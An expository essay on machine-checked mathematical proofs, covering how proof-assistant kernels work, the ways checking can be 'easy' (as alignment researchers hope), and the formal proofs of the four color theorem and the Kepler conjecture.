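# Machine-checked mathematical proofs as the limiting case of easy verification

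## How a machine checks a proof, and three meanings of easy checking

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so precise that every step applies a fixed logical rule. People write formal proofs with programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. In each program, a small component called the kernel checks the finished proof, and a theorem counts as proved only once the kernel accepts it. Barendregt's *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (2007) names the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn as the principal founder of the technique, though John McCarthy had described machine proof-checking some years earlier. Lean's largest body of formal proofs is Mathlib, a community library of formal mathematics. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), count 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in it, from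 772 contributors.

Many researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, hold that judging a piece of work is easier than doing it, and so hope to supervise systems more able than themselves. Their strongest example is formal proof, where a kernel can check a proof of millions of lines that no person could read through. How well the example supports their argument depends on what the kernel does with a proof, and on what people have to do before and after the check.

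### A small proof in Lean

Suppose "p and q" is true. Then "q and p" is true as well. With p and q as explicit inputs, the proof that Freer and Subramanian give for this in Lean looks as follows:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the second line is the proof. The letter `h` names an assumed proof of "p and q". `h.right` extracts the proof of q from it, `h.left` extracts the proof of p, and `And.intro` combines them into a proof of "q and p".

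Lean treats every proposition as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof of the proposition as a term (an expression) of that type. Just as 3 is a term of the type of natural numbers, a proof `h` of "p and q" is a term of the type "p and q". A proof that one proposition implies another is a function that turns proofs of the first into proofs of the second. To check a proof, the kernel therefore works out the type of an expression and compares it with the theorem's statement, which is also a type.

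Before that happens, a part of Lean called the elaborator fills in whatever the user left implicit. The result is the proof term, which the kernel receives:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The online book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel's rules for each kind of expression. Under these rules, the kernel checks this term as follows.

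1. The term starts with `fun`, so it is a function. For each input the kernel confirms that the declared type really is a type, then puts a fresh symbol of that type in the input's place. It now has two arbitrary propositions p and q, and a symbol h of type "p and q".
2. The kernel looks up `And.intro` in its table of declarations. The entry reads: for any propositions a and b, a proof of a and a proof of b together give a proof of "a and b". With q for a and p for b, the kernel now needs a proof of q, then a proof of p.
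3. The term supplies `And.right p q h` for the proof of q. According to the table, `And.right` takes a proof of "p and q" and returns a proof of q. The type of h is "p and q", so the types agree.
4. The kernel treats `And.left p q h` the same way and obtains a proof of p, as `And.intro` requires. The whole body therefore has the type "q and p".
5. The kernel puts the inputs back and arrives at the type of the full term: for all p and q, "p and q" implies "q and p".
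6. It compares this type with the statement of the theorem. The two match, and the kernel accepts.

If the user had written `h.left h.right` by mistake, the kernel would have stopped with an error at step 3, where it would have found a proof of p when the rule requires a proof of q. The kernel only looks up, substitutes and compares, without searching for anything.

Users rarely write the terms for long proofs by hand. Instead, they write tactics, which are short commands that run programs to find and build the term. A single call to the tactic `simp` can start a long search. The kernel checks only the resulting term, so a bug in a tactic can waste the user's time but cannot make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof.

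A proof term is shorter than a logician's derivation, which lists every application of every rule. The Lean Language Reference, in *The Type System*, explains that a checker can reconstruct the derivation from the term, so the derivation doesn't need to be stored. Andrej Bauer, in *What is a formal proof?* on the blog Mathematics and Computation, writes that such systems store instructions for rebuilding the proof, and that the complete derivation exists only while the checker runs.

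### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

An accepted proof is only as trustworthy as the kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel, the hardware, and the axioms, which together make up the trusted base. The size of this base matters, as Pollack (1997) illustrates in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* with a remark by J Moore about his own prover, NQTHM. Moore said that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe the theorems NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer.

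De Bruijn proposed that a proof assistant write out each proof in full so that a separate program can check it again. The system that found the proof can be large and faulty, but the program that rechecks it must be small enough for a person to verify its code by hand. A proof assistant that makes this possible satisfies the de Bruijn criterion. Lean does so by exporting its proof terms to a file. Someone who distrusts Lean can write a checker in another programming language and run it on the file. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes writing such a checker as more than an afternoon's work but within reach of an amateur.

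The other design came from a shortage of memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes how Robin Milner's 1972 proof assistant, Stanford LCF, kept filling the memory of a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner stored only theorems and not their proofs. The program has a protected data type for theorems, and the programming language allows values of that type to be created only through a few functions, one for each rule of the logic. One function takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B". Another takes "A" and "B" and returns "A and B". Any other code in the system can call these functions in any order, and may fail to prove what it was meant to prove, but it cannot create a theorem without them. Isabelle and HOL Light both use this design.

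Paulson insists that the LCF design is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion and does not satisfy it, because no certificate remains to recheck after the run, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel. How much is lost is disputed. Bauer argues, in the discussion below his essay, that carrying out a logical step is exactly as complicated as checking someone else's record of it, so a stored derivation adds no confidence, but a second implementation of the kernel does. His argument seems right when the parties cooperate and can rerun each other's files. It is less persuasive when the recipient distrusts the sender and would rather not run the sender's programs at all, which is the situation that matters for AI-written proofs.

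Kernels vary in size. Lean's has about 8,000 lines of C++. *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, an older project proposal by Wiedijk, put HOL Light's at 700 lines, Isabelle's at 5,000 and Coq's at 14,000. It also gives typical error rates of two bugs per thousand lines for production software and 0.1 per thousand for NASA's space missions. Those rates would naively imply between one and sixteen bugs in 8,000 lines, though most kernel bugs would make the kernel crash or reject good proofs. Soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of a false statement, are rarer, but kernels have had them. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic as strong as the ones these kernels implement cannot prove its own consistency, so the most developers can prove inside it is that the kernel implements the logic correctly. In practice they also rely on independent checkers. According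 to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean now ships with five kernels, and to be accepted, an erroneous proof would have to exploit a fault in every one the user runs.

### Cost, capability and reliability

The claim that checking is easier than proving can mean at least three things, and people who discuss it often slide between them.

In the cost sense, checking is easy when judging a piece of work takes less time and money than producing it. For formal proof the difference is large. Hundreds of people needed years to write Mathlib. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that benchmarks checkers for Lean, runs them on an export of the whole library. Its page *Test "mathlib"* lists the file at 5.9 gigabytes, or 112.1 million lines, and the fastest checker's time as 63 seconds. Lean's official kernel took 33.7 minutes, according to the page *Checker "official"*. Checking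 is also fast on ordinary hardware without heavily tuned code. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, rechecked an earlier Mathlib and the libraries it depends on in 59 minutes on a single thread of a laptop processor, using a checker written in Lean itself.

On the capability reading, a judge can be less able than the producer and still judge correctly. The kernel is an extreme case because it has no mathematical ability and could not have found the proof of "q and p" above. Freer and Subramanian compare the arrangement to cryptography, where a prover of unlimited ability gives a certificate to a simple verifier. They conclude that an AI system searching for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, because the kernel's acceptance does not depend on trusting the system.

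In the reliability sense, checking is easy when verdicts on the work are wrong less often than the work itself. The alternative to a machine here is an expert reader, who gets tired and skips steps that look routine. Pollack remarks that everyone has believed a proof and later found an error in it, and he holds that formal proof can reach higher confidence than conventional proof. He concedes it is odd that belief in a machine's verdict depends on the physical behaviour of chips in a way that belief in a proof one has followed oneself does not. He thinks this worry is small in practice, because a proof can go through checkers on several unrelated machines, and it would be incredible for all of them to fail in the same way.

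Outside formal proof, checking can easily meet one of these meanings of "easy" and fail another. A referee who skims a paper spends a tiny fraction of the author's effort but may well misjudge the proof. Clement Lam's proof that no finite projective plane of order 10 exists took several thousand hours of supercomputer time. Checking it by running the search again with different programs requires little insight, but takes about as much computation as the original. Formal proof is unusual in that checking seems to be easy in all three senses at once.

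### What the theory guarantees

A derivation can be written out in full as a numbered list, where each line names the rule it uses and the earlier lines it depends on. A checker goes through the list once, comparing a few formulas at each line with the pattern of the named rule, so the checking time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

Finding a derivation is a different kind of problem from checking one. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every statement of predicate logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether a proof exists. Barendregt uses this result to show that some theorems have only very long proofs. Suppose that every theorem of length $n$ had a proof shorter than $n^{n!}$. A program could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by generating all texts up to that length and checking each. Turing's result rules out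 such a program, so for some $n$ there is a theorem of length $n$ whose shortest proof is at least $n^{n!}$ long. At $n = 5$ this bound already has 84 digits. The same argument works for any other bound that a program can compute. Barendregt cautions that these theorems need not be interesting.

If the length of a proof is limited, a computer can in principle determine whether one exists by trying every possibility. Deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols is a problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size (here the length of the statement plus $n$). For the usual logical systems, the problem is also NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. So unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves it in polynomial time for every statement.

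These results concern the worst case, so they don't establish how hard any particular theorem is to prove, and mathematicians and AI systems find proofs all the time. They also apply mainly to "easy" in the sense of needing little computation, since a checker can run in linear time and still have a bug.

Real kernels differ from the numbered list in one important way, which is that they compute. Lean's kernel treats two expressions as interchangeable if calculation brings them to the same form, so a proof of "2 + 2 = 4" needs only the instruction to work out both sides. Computation can make a proof far shorter, but it can also make the proof take far longer to check. Pollack gives the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no computer could ever write down its value at 100. One could prove that ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by telling the kernel to evaluate the left-hand side.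 That proof is correct and only a line long, but the check would never finish. A proof that uses the general fact "n − n = 0 for every n" is just as short and can be checked almost instantly.

A prover can often reduce the checker's work by recording the intermediate stages of a calculation, but this makes the file longer. In Lean, the tactic `decide` runs a calculation inside the kernel, while `native_decide` runs it as compiled code. The compiled code can be 10,000 times faster, by Freer and Subramanian's figure, but using it adds the compiler to the trusted base. Checking time is thus proportional to length for derivations written out in full. For the compressed proofs that people actually exchange, this holds only as far as the people writing them have kept the calculations manageable.

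A failed check gives almost no information about whether the theorem is true. The proof may contain a gap or a slip, or the calculation may have exceeded a time limit. Lean's checker also rejects some proofs that the rules of its logic permit, and Carneiro describes terms on which the checking procedure would run forever. His own program stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib. Showing that a statement is false requires a proof of its negation that the kernel accepts. Acceptance, by contrast, is very informative, and this difference matters when using the kernel as a model for judging other kinds of work.

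### The price of writing everything out

Checking is easy because the prover has already supplied every step in a form that leaves the checker only calculations to do. This makes proofs longer, as de Bruijn noticed early, when he and his colleagues translated textbook mathematics into his formal language Automath. He called the ratio of formal to ordinary length the loss factor, estimated it at "something like 10 or 20", and observed that it stayed constant from the beginning of a book to the end.

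In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk renamed this ratio after de Bruijn and defined it as the size of a formal text divided by the size of the informal text it translates. He compresses both files first so that long variable names and blank spaces do not count. His first example was Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which carefully builds up arithmetic as far as the complex numbers. The informal text compressed to 42 kilobytes and the Automath version to 155 kilobytes, a factor of 3.7. Two examples in the Mizar system gave factors of 3.1 and 4.1. On a later web page, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, Wiedijk lists results between 0.44 and 8.8, most of them close to four. He suspects they cluster because people tend to choose texts whose difficulty suits their system.

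The factor of four understates the work of formalizing a proof because it measures only length, and a line of formal proof can take far longer to write than a line of prose. It also leaves out any mathematics that the project needs but the library lacks, which somebody has to formalize too. Freer and Subramanian report that a formal proof of de Finetti's theorem, a classical result in probability, took more than 43,000 lines of Lean, with most of the effort going into measure theory that Mathlib did not yet contain.

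Whether machine checking is easy in the sense of taking little effort therefore depends on what one compares it with. The kernel's half hour takes little effort compared with producing the formal proof. But a journal editor with an ordinary paper must choose between a referee who reads it in a few weeks and a team that first has to formalize it, and the machine check has usually taken more work. This changes when the prover writes in Lean from the start, as some AI systems do, because the prover then does the formalizing instead of the checker.

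### Pollack's two questions

Pollack begins his paper by imagining that someone hands over some computer files and claims they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient has to settle whether the files really contain a derivation in the formal system, and whether the statement derived is really Fermat's Last Theorem.

A machine can answer the question about the derivation, but a person has to answer the question about the theorem, because it depends partly on the informal meaning that mathematicians attach to the words. The recipient needs to read only the assumptions, the formal statement, the definitions it uses, and the definitions that those rest on in turn, and can skip the lemmas. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and stating it takes little beyond whole numbers, addition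 and powers. Pollack concludes that this reading is no harder than it is for a conventional proof, whose reader must also understand what it claims to prove.

That is fair for Fermat, but formal definitions can differ from ordinary ones in ways that are easy to miss. Mathlib contains a lemma that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹, without conditions. The textbook rule requires either that x is nonzero or that p is at least 1. Freer and Subramanian explain that the lemma is correct because Lean's function `deriv` returns 0 wherever a derivative does not exist. The kernel therefore correctly accepts the lemma, but a reader who takes it for the textbook rule will misunderstand what Lean has proved. None of the three readings helps with this sort of mistake, which someone who knows the mathematics has to judge by eye.

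Paulson considers the danger modest in pure mathematics, where the definitions are mostly given in advance, and much greater when a formal statement describes something in the world. A dishonest prover increases the danger in either case. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that a bare kernel does not guard against a prover who changes a definition deep in the file, where no referee will look, or who hides the change with characters that look alike on screen. The Lean Language Reference recommends that whoever sets the problem write the statement beforehand, in their own file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using the same definitions. This protects the recipient from a substituted statement, but not from having written the wrong one themselves.

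Pollack hoped that shared libraries would make formal statements easier to judge. Mathematicians do not redefine the natural numbers for every theorem, and he expected formal mathematics to build a similar common stock of definitions that many people have examined and used. The reader of a new statement built from those definitions would then have to judge only the new part.

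## The four color theorem: checking a proof no person could read through

According to the four color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that regions sharing a border get different colors. Francis Guthrie guessed this in 1852 while coloring a map of the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. Every correct proof known today relies on a computer for part of the work because there are too many cases for people to check. So no reader can settle unaided whether the files contain a proof, which was half of what Pollack asked.

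### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's argument starts by supposing that some maps need five colors and picking one with as few regions as possible. He only needs to consider maps where exactly three regions meet at every corner. By Euler's formula, the regions of such a map have 6 − 12/F neighbors on average, where F is the number of regions, so at least one region has five neighbors or fewer. Kempe removes that region. The remaining map is smaller than the smallest map that needs five colors, so it can be colored with four, and he then has to put the region back and color it. If its neighbors use only three colors, the fourth is free. If they use all four, Kempe takes a connected group of regions in two colors, say red and green, and swaps the two colors throughout the group, which leaves a valid coloring. For a region with four neighbors, one such swap always frees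 a color. For a region with five, he sometimes needed two swaps, and he overlooked that the first can break up the group on which the second depends.

Later proofs keep this plan. A set of map fragments is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them, and a fragment is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it. An unavoidable set of reducible fragments therefore proves the theorem. Kempe's set consisted of single regions with two, three, four or five neighbors, but he failed to prove that the region with five neighbors was reducible. His successors replaced that region with larger fragments, called configurations.

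George Birkhoff found the first useful reducible configuration in 1913, a clump of four five-sided regions inside a ring of six others. If the clump is removed and the rest of the map is colored, the ring can be colored in 31 ways, apart from renaming the colors. Some of these colorings can be extended to the four inner regions. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), works through one that can't, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. If no chain of regions colored 1 or 4 outside the clump links the first ring region to the third, one can swap 1 and 4 in the connected group containing the first. The ring becomes 4, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 or 4, 2, 1, 3, 4, 2, and both can be extended. If there is such a chain, it separates the second ring region from the fourth and sixth. One can then swap 2 and 3 in the connected group containing the second region without affecting the other two, and the resulting 1,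 3, 1, 3, 1, 2 can also be extended. Similar arguments handle the other bad colorings, sometimes using cases already settled, so the configuration is reducible.

A ring of 14 regions has almost 200,000 colorings. A single configuration of that size has about 20 million cases when the possible arrangements of chains are also counted.

Showing that a set is unavoidable takes a different argument, which Heinrich Heesch developed. In the version Thomas describes, a region with d neighbors starts with a charge of 10(6 − d), so a five-sided region has 10 and a seven-sided one −10. The total is 120 for every map. Fixed rules then move small amounts of charge between nearby regions. Because the total stays positive, some region must end up with positive charge, and the proof has to show that a reducible configuration lies close to any such region. This is fairly easy if the region has at most six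 neighbors or at least twelve. If it has seven to eleven, this takes a long search through possible neighborhoods.

### The proofs of 1976 and 1997

Heesch's attempts led to rings of 18 regions, too large for the computers of his day. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, adjusted the rules by trial and error until no ring had more than 14. By Thomas's count, their 1976 proof used 487 rules and 1,476 configurations. It took about 1,200 hours of computer time and came with 400 microfiche pages of diagrams and small verifications. Appel and Haken acknowledged that few mathematicians had read it in any detail. The most thorough reader Thomas knew of was a student, Ulrich Schmidt, who got through about 40 percent of the first part in the year allowed for his master's thesis.

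Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, retell Appel's story of an early talk at Berkeley, where listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer and those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger listeners had reason to doubt the hand calculation, because Appel and Haken had checked unavoidability by hand, in some 10,000 cases, and several small errors turned up in that part of the proof.

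Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof, soon gave up, and worked out their own, which appeared in 1997. Their proof uses 633 configurations and 32 rules, and computers carry out both case analyses. The unavoidability part has about 13,000 lines, and a person could check any one of them with some thought, but Thomas admits that he and his coauthors lack the persistence to check them all. Three students wrote independent programs, which between them confirmed both parts. This is better evidence than rerunning the same program, which would repeat any mistakes its programmer had made. But nobody had proved that any of the programs did what the argument required.

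### Proof by reflection

In 2000, Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, set out only to see how fast Coq, now called Rocq, could run one of these checks. He and Benjamin Werner ended up proving a version of the reducibility program correct. But as Gonthier recalls in *Formal Proof* (2008), somebody still had to judge whether the statement they had proved about the program was the right one. He decided that the only solution was to formalize the whole theorem, and he finished in 2005.

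Writing out every case as a chain of logical steps was impossible. In *Preuves Formelles Calculatoires*, Werner (2026) reports the logician Jean-Louis Krivine's remark that such a text would probably be longer than all the mathematics written so far. Gonthier instead used proof by reflection, which relies on the kernel's ability to calculate.

1. He wrote a program in Coq's own language, `check_reducible`, which takes a short code for a configuration and returns true or false.
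2. He defined separately, in mathematical terms, what it means for a configuration to be reducible. The name of this property is `cfreducible`.
3. He proved, once and for all configurations, that an answer of "true" can be relied on:

```
Lemma check_reducible_valid :
  forall cf : config, check_reducible cf = true -> cfreducible cf.
```

4. To prove a particular configuration reducible, he applied this lemma to it. That leaves the claim that the program returns true. The kernel runs the program, gets true, and has only "true = true" left to accept.

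The lemma applies only when the program answers "true". Missing some reducible configurations would have kept Gonthier from completing the proof, but it could not have made the proof wrong. He could also use intricate algorithms, because the kernel checked the proof that the program was correct. Robertson and his colleagues had kept their programs simple so that people could review them.

The whole development came to about 60,000 lines. Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (2005) reports that Coq took three days to check it, and that a single configuration with a ring of 14 could take an hour. The 1997 programs had taken only three hours, on machines ten years older. Measured by computing time, then, this is a poor example of easy checking. When a proof consists largely of calculation, the kernel has to do the calculation itself, and it does so more slowly than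 an unverified program. Checking did avoid the work of search, because Gonthier took over the finished list of configurations and the 32 rules, and Coq did not have to repeat the trial and error that had produced them.

The graph theory unexpectedly took years of human effort, while the reducibility program, the kind of program that had made mathematicians uneasy in 1976, took a few months of part-time work. People see from a picture that they can cut a map along a ring of regions and glue it back together, but Gonthier had to find definitions from which Coq could derive this.

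Gonthier stresses that nothing in the trusted base is specific to the four color theorem, so other users of Coq and the same computers constantly test it. But reflection complicates the kernel, which must run programs as well as check logical steps. Werner concedes that a reasonably fast mechanism for running programs takes more than a few lines of code, and that anyone who accepts a proof of this kind has to trust such a mechanism blindly at some point. The stored proof records the logical steps but not the calculation, so an independent checker must also be able to run the programs. Rocq's *package coq-fourcolor* (2026) offers the development for installation, so doubters can try checking it themselves.

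### What the reader has to judge

The theorem that Coq accepted is short:

```
Theorem four_color : forall m : map R,
  simple_map m -> map_colorable 4 m.
```

Here R stands for the real numbers, and the theorem's meaning depends on the definitions of `map`, `simple_map` and `map_colorable`. A map is a collection of non-overlapping regions, each a set of points in the plane. It is simple if each region is in one piece and contains none of its own border points. A corner is a point that lies in, or on the border of, at least three regions. Two regions are adjacent if they touch at some point that is not a corner.

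Dropping any of these conditions can make the theorem false. If a region could consist of several pieces, like a country with colonies, a map might need more than four colors, and with two pieces per region it might need 12. If touching at a corner counted, a pie cut into ten slices would need ten colors. Under the formal definition of a corner, a whole line segment can consist of corners when borders oscillate like the curve sin(1/x), and regions that touch only along that segment do not count as adjacent. No atlas contains such borders, so the formal statement still covers every map Guthrie could have had in mind. It also covers maps with infinitely many regions.

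Gonthier did almost all of the work on something else. He represented maps as hypermaps, which are finite sets of points called darts with three functions e, n and f. Applying f, then n, then e to any dart leads back to the same dart. The cycles of the three functions play the part of edges, nodes and faces, and a hypermap is planar if

$$E + N + F = D + 2C,$$

where E, N and F count the cycles, D the darts and C the connected pieces. A program can test this without any drawing. Gonthier (2008), in *The Four Colour Theorem*, says that the rigor of the computer proof forced this strict separation of combinatorics from topology.

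Gonthier at first proved the theorem only for hypermaps. Then he noticed that readers would have to understand some 5,000 lines of combinatorics to be sure that "planar" and "colorable" were defined correctly. So he added a proof connecting the plane to hypermaps, which lays a grid over the map and approximates each region with grid squares. Since the kernel checks this step too, hypermaps do not appear in the final statement. A bad definition of a hypermap might have prevented him from finishing the proof, but it could not have changed the theorem he proved.

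The definitions a reader must judge take up about 30 lines on topology and 200 on the real numbers according to Gonthier's 2005 report, or 40 and 100 according to the 2008 article. Either total is less than half a percent of the whole proof, and the topology is undergraduate material. Gonthier describes the real numbers by axioms. If those axioms contradicted each other, no number system would satisfy them and the theorem would be trivially true. He therefore constructed a number system that satisfies them and proved that any other is essentially the same. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the construction.

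This supports the capability reading well. A person who could not have found or followed the proof can still judge whether it proves the right theorem.

### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

Scientific American's *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem* (1977) announced "a new kind of proof". Two years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that it changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, a traditional proof is convincing, formalizable, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look through it and check it. The 1976 proof is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Belief in the theorem therefore depends partly on how well a machine works, as does belief in an experimental result. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first mathematical theorem people knew from experience, and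 that mathematics could no longer claim more certainty than natural science.

Philosophers objected to Tymoczko's argument on different grounds. Teller (1980) thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. In his view, a brilliant mathematician's proof is not a different kind of proof just because a colleague cannot follow it, and neither is a computer's. Detlefsen and Luker (1980) accepted that the calculation is partly empirical but denied that this was new, since long calculations by hand are too. Prawitz (2008) agreed that people know the theorem partly from experience, but he did not think this made it less certain, because a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

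The history of the problem supports Prawitz. Anyone could survey Kempe's proof, yet its error went unnoticed for eleven years. Gonthier's work also changes what a person can survey. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from the philosopher Bassler between checking every step of a proof and seeing why the steps are enough. A person still cannot check all 20 million cases, but can now read Gonthier's proof that running the program settles them.

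The proof still depends on machines. According to Werner, Gonthier, like Pollack, suggests that doubters rerun the check on other machines and kernels. Werner likens this to varying the conditions of an experiment. Tymoczko's comparison to experiment seems right to that extent, though he drew too gloomy a conclusion from it.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman has a related worry about Lean. In his November 2026 essay *Human skepticism and formal verification*, on Proofs and Prompts, he writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Friedman takes from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes the idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives in only when forced to, and Lean can fill the skeptic's role. But he also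 holds, following the mathematician David Bessis, that mathematicians use doubt to correct their own mental pictures, and this does not happen when a kernel checks the proof for them. For example, someone who tries hard to imagine a straight line crossing a circle three times comes to see why it is impossible.

"Appeal to authority" fairly describes believing a theorem on hearing that Lean accepted its proof, without checking further. It is less fair to someone who reruns the check and reads the definitions. It also describes how most mathematicians have always believed most theorems, including the four color theorem, since few of them read Appel and Haken. Friedman makes a stronger point when he says that a certificate doesn't give its recipient any understanding.

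### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Werner, who worked on the formal proof, agrees that when a proof runs through hundreds of millions of cases, it is hard to say why four colors suffice. He writes that the most anyone can claim is to have verified that they do.

Gonthier is more hopeful, because having to spell out every step led him to new mathematics. He found a version of the Jordan curve theorem (a closed curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside) for hypermaps and showed that it is equivalent to Euler's formula. He also found a much simpler test for whether a configuration occurs in a map, and proved that it suffices. Casselman (2008) remarks in *About the Cover* that formalizing a proof very often makes the original clearer to people. But these discoveries are about how the proof fits together, and don't explain why a set like the 633 configurations should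 exist. Thomas says that some of the 32 rules came from trial and error, with no geometric idea behind them.

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time Coloring* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on that question without a formal proof. It shows that a large map can be simplified in many places, where earlier proofs guaranteed only one. The number of these places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and they occur even where regions have six neighbors on average. As a result, a computer can color a map of n regions in time proportional to n log n, compared with n² for the 1997 method. The proof uses more than 8,200 configurations, and its programs take a couple of hours to run on a 256-core machine.

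Inoue and colleagues explain that a formal proof would need a proof assistant with a formal account of C++, since the calculation is too large for a slow language. Gonthier managed without a formal account of C by rewriting the programs in Coq's language, so the obstacle is probably speed. Much like readers in 1997, readers of the new proof can follow the argument but have to convince themselves that the code carries it out. The team also asked Google's Gemini to check the proof, but notes that this doesn't guarantee the proof is correct.

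## The Kepler conjecture: twenty work-years to make a proof checkable

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement, the face-centered cubic packing, fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that no regular lattice does better, but irregular arrangements are much harder to rule out. Nobody managed it until Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Like the proofs of the four color theorem, it relied on computers. Twelve expert referees worked on it for years and then gave up, and Hales turned to formal proof.

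### The proof of 1998

A packing has infinitely many balls, so the proof first has to reduce the problem to a few of them. For disks in the plane, it is enough to give each disk a cell, consisting of all points closer to its center than to any other center, and show that no cell is smaller than those in the densest packing. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) explains that this method fails in space because a ball's cell can be a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the cells in Kepler's packing. Hales and Ferguson needed a more intricate division of space to get the exact bound by looking only at one ball and its near neighbors.

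The rest of the proof covers the possible arrangements of those neighbors. Each arrangement gives a planar graph, with one dot for each neighboring ball and lines that join the dots without crossing. Hales listed the properties that this graph must have if the packing is a counterexample, and he calls a graph with all of them tame. One computer program listed the tame graphs. For each graph, a second program loosened the conditions that real balls would have to meet into linear inequalities and showed that these contradict each other. The argument also relied throughout on nonlinear inequalities about lengths, angles and volumes, which a third program proved. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams (2016) puts the proof at 300 pages of text and 40,000 lines of code.

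### What the referees could certify

The *Annals of Mathematics* had reason to be careful with Hales's proof. Around 1990, Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, had claimed a proof of the conjecture, and Hales had published counterexamples to it. American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing* reported a suggestion by Robert Connelly of Cornell that checking Hales's proof might be more like replicating an experiment than reading line by line.

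After five years the referees had found no error, but according to Adams they would only say that they were "99% certain". Henry Cohn, a journal editor, explains in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that the proof seemed to them to work, but they lacked the time and energy to verify everything. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review. According to Lagarias, the referees checked many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct every time, and were strongly convinced that the approach was sound. The full proof came out in 2006, and the journal adopted a policy that referees need not check the computer part of such a proof line by line, but should examine how the authors guarded against mistakes.

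The referees were right about the theorem, but the proof contained a mistake in the "main estimate", technically the hardest part of the text. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), by Hales and five colleagues, described and repaired it. Checking a sample of steps is a poor way to find such a mistake. If one of a proof's thousand steps is wrong, a reader who checks a hundred at random has a one-in-ten chance of checking that step.

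### Rewriting the proof for a machine

Hales announced the formal project in January 2003 and called it Flyspeck, an expansion of FPK, short for "Formal Proof of Kepler". He said he wanted to bypass the referees.

Hales's team formalized a revised version of the 1998 proof. When Hales tried to describe the original division of space in enough detail, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different division, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. He also used hypermaps, as Gonthier had for the four color theorem. The new text consisted of about 700 lemmas, and Hales offered a cash bounty for a formal proof of each one. About ten people, some in Hanoi, earned bounties. Hales checked their files by running them through HOL Light.

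The finished formal proof therefore confirms Kepler's conjecture but not the proof that the referees read. Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original text or its code. They report correcting hundreds of small errors during the project. One was a bug in a symmetry-based shortcut in Hales's old Java program for listing graphs. The 1998 calculation happened not to run the faulty lines, so its output was correct, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the new proof.

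### Checking the four parts

The team finished in 2014. The formal version of the text is about 450,000 lines long. HOL Light's logic has only ten basic rules. The program expands the formal version into 1.3 billion applications of these rules, which takes about five hours on one processor.

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had formalized the list of graphs in Isabelle much earlier. They rewrote Hales's program in Isabelle's language and proved that its output includes every tame graph. For the final version of the proof, the program goes through about two billion graphs in a few hours and produces a list of 18,762 entries, called the archive. Like Gonthier's `check_reducible`, this program can safely err in one direction. Including a graph that is not tame only gives a later step one more candidate to eliminate, whereas missing a tame graph could leave a counterexample undetected.

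HOL Light then had to confirm, for every graph in the archive, that the linear inequalities contradict each other. With difficult cases split into several, this came to 43,078 systems of inequalities. A small one, adapted from an example by Hales and colleagues, is

$$x - 1.42y \le 3.15, \qquad x + y \le 6, \qquad x \ge 5.$$

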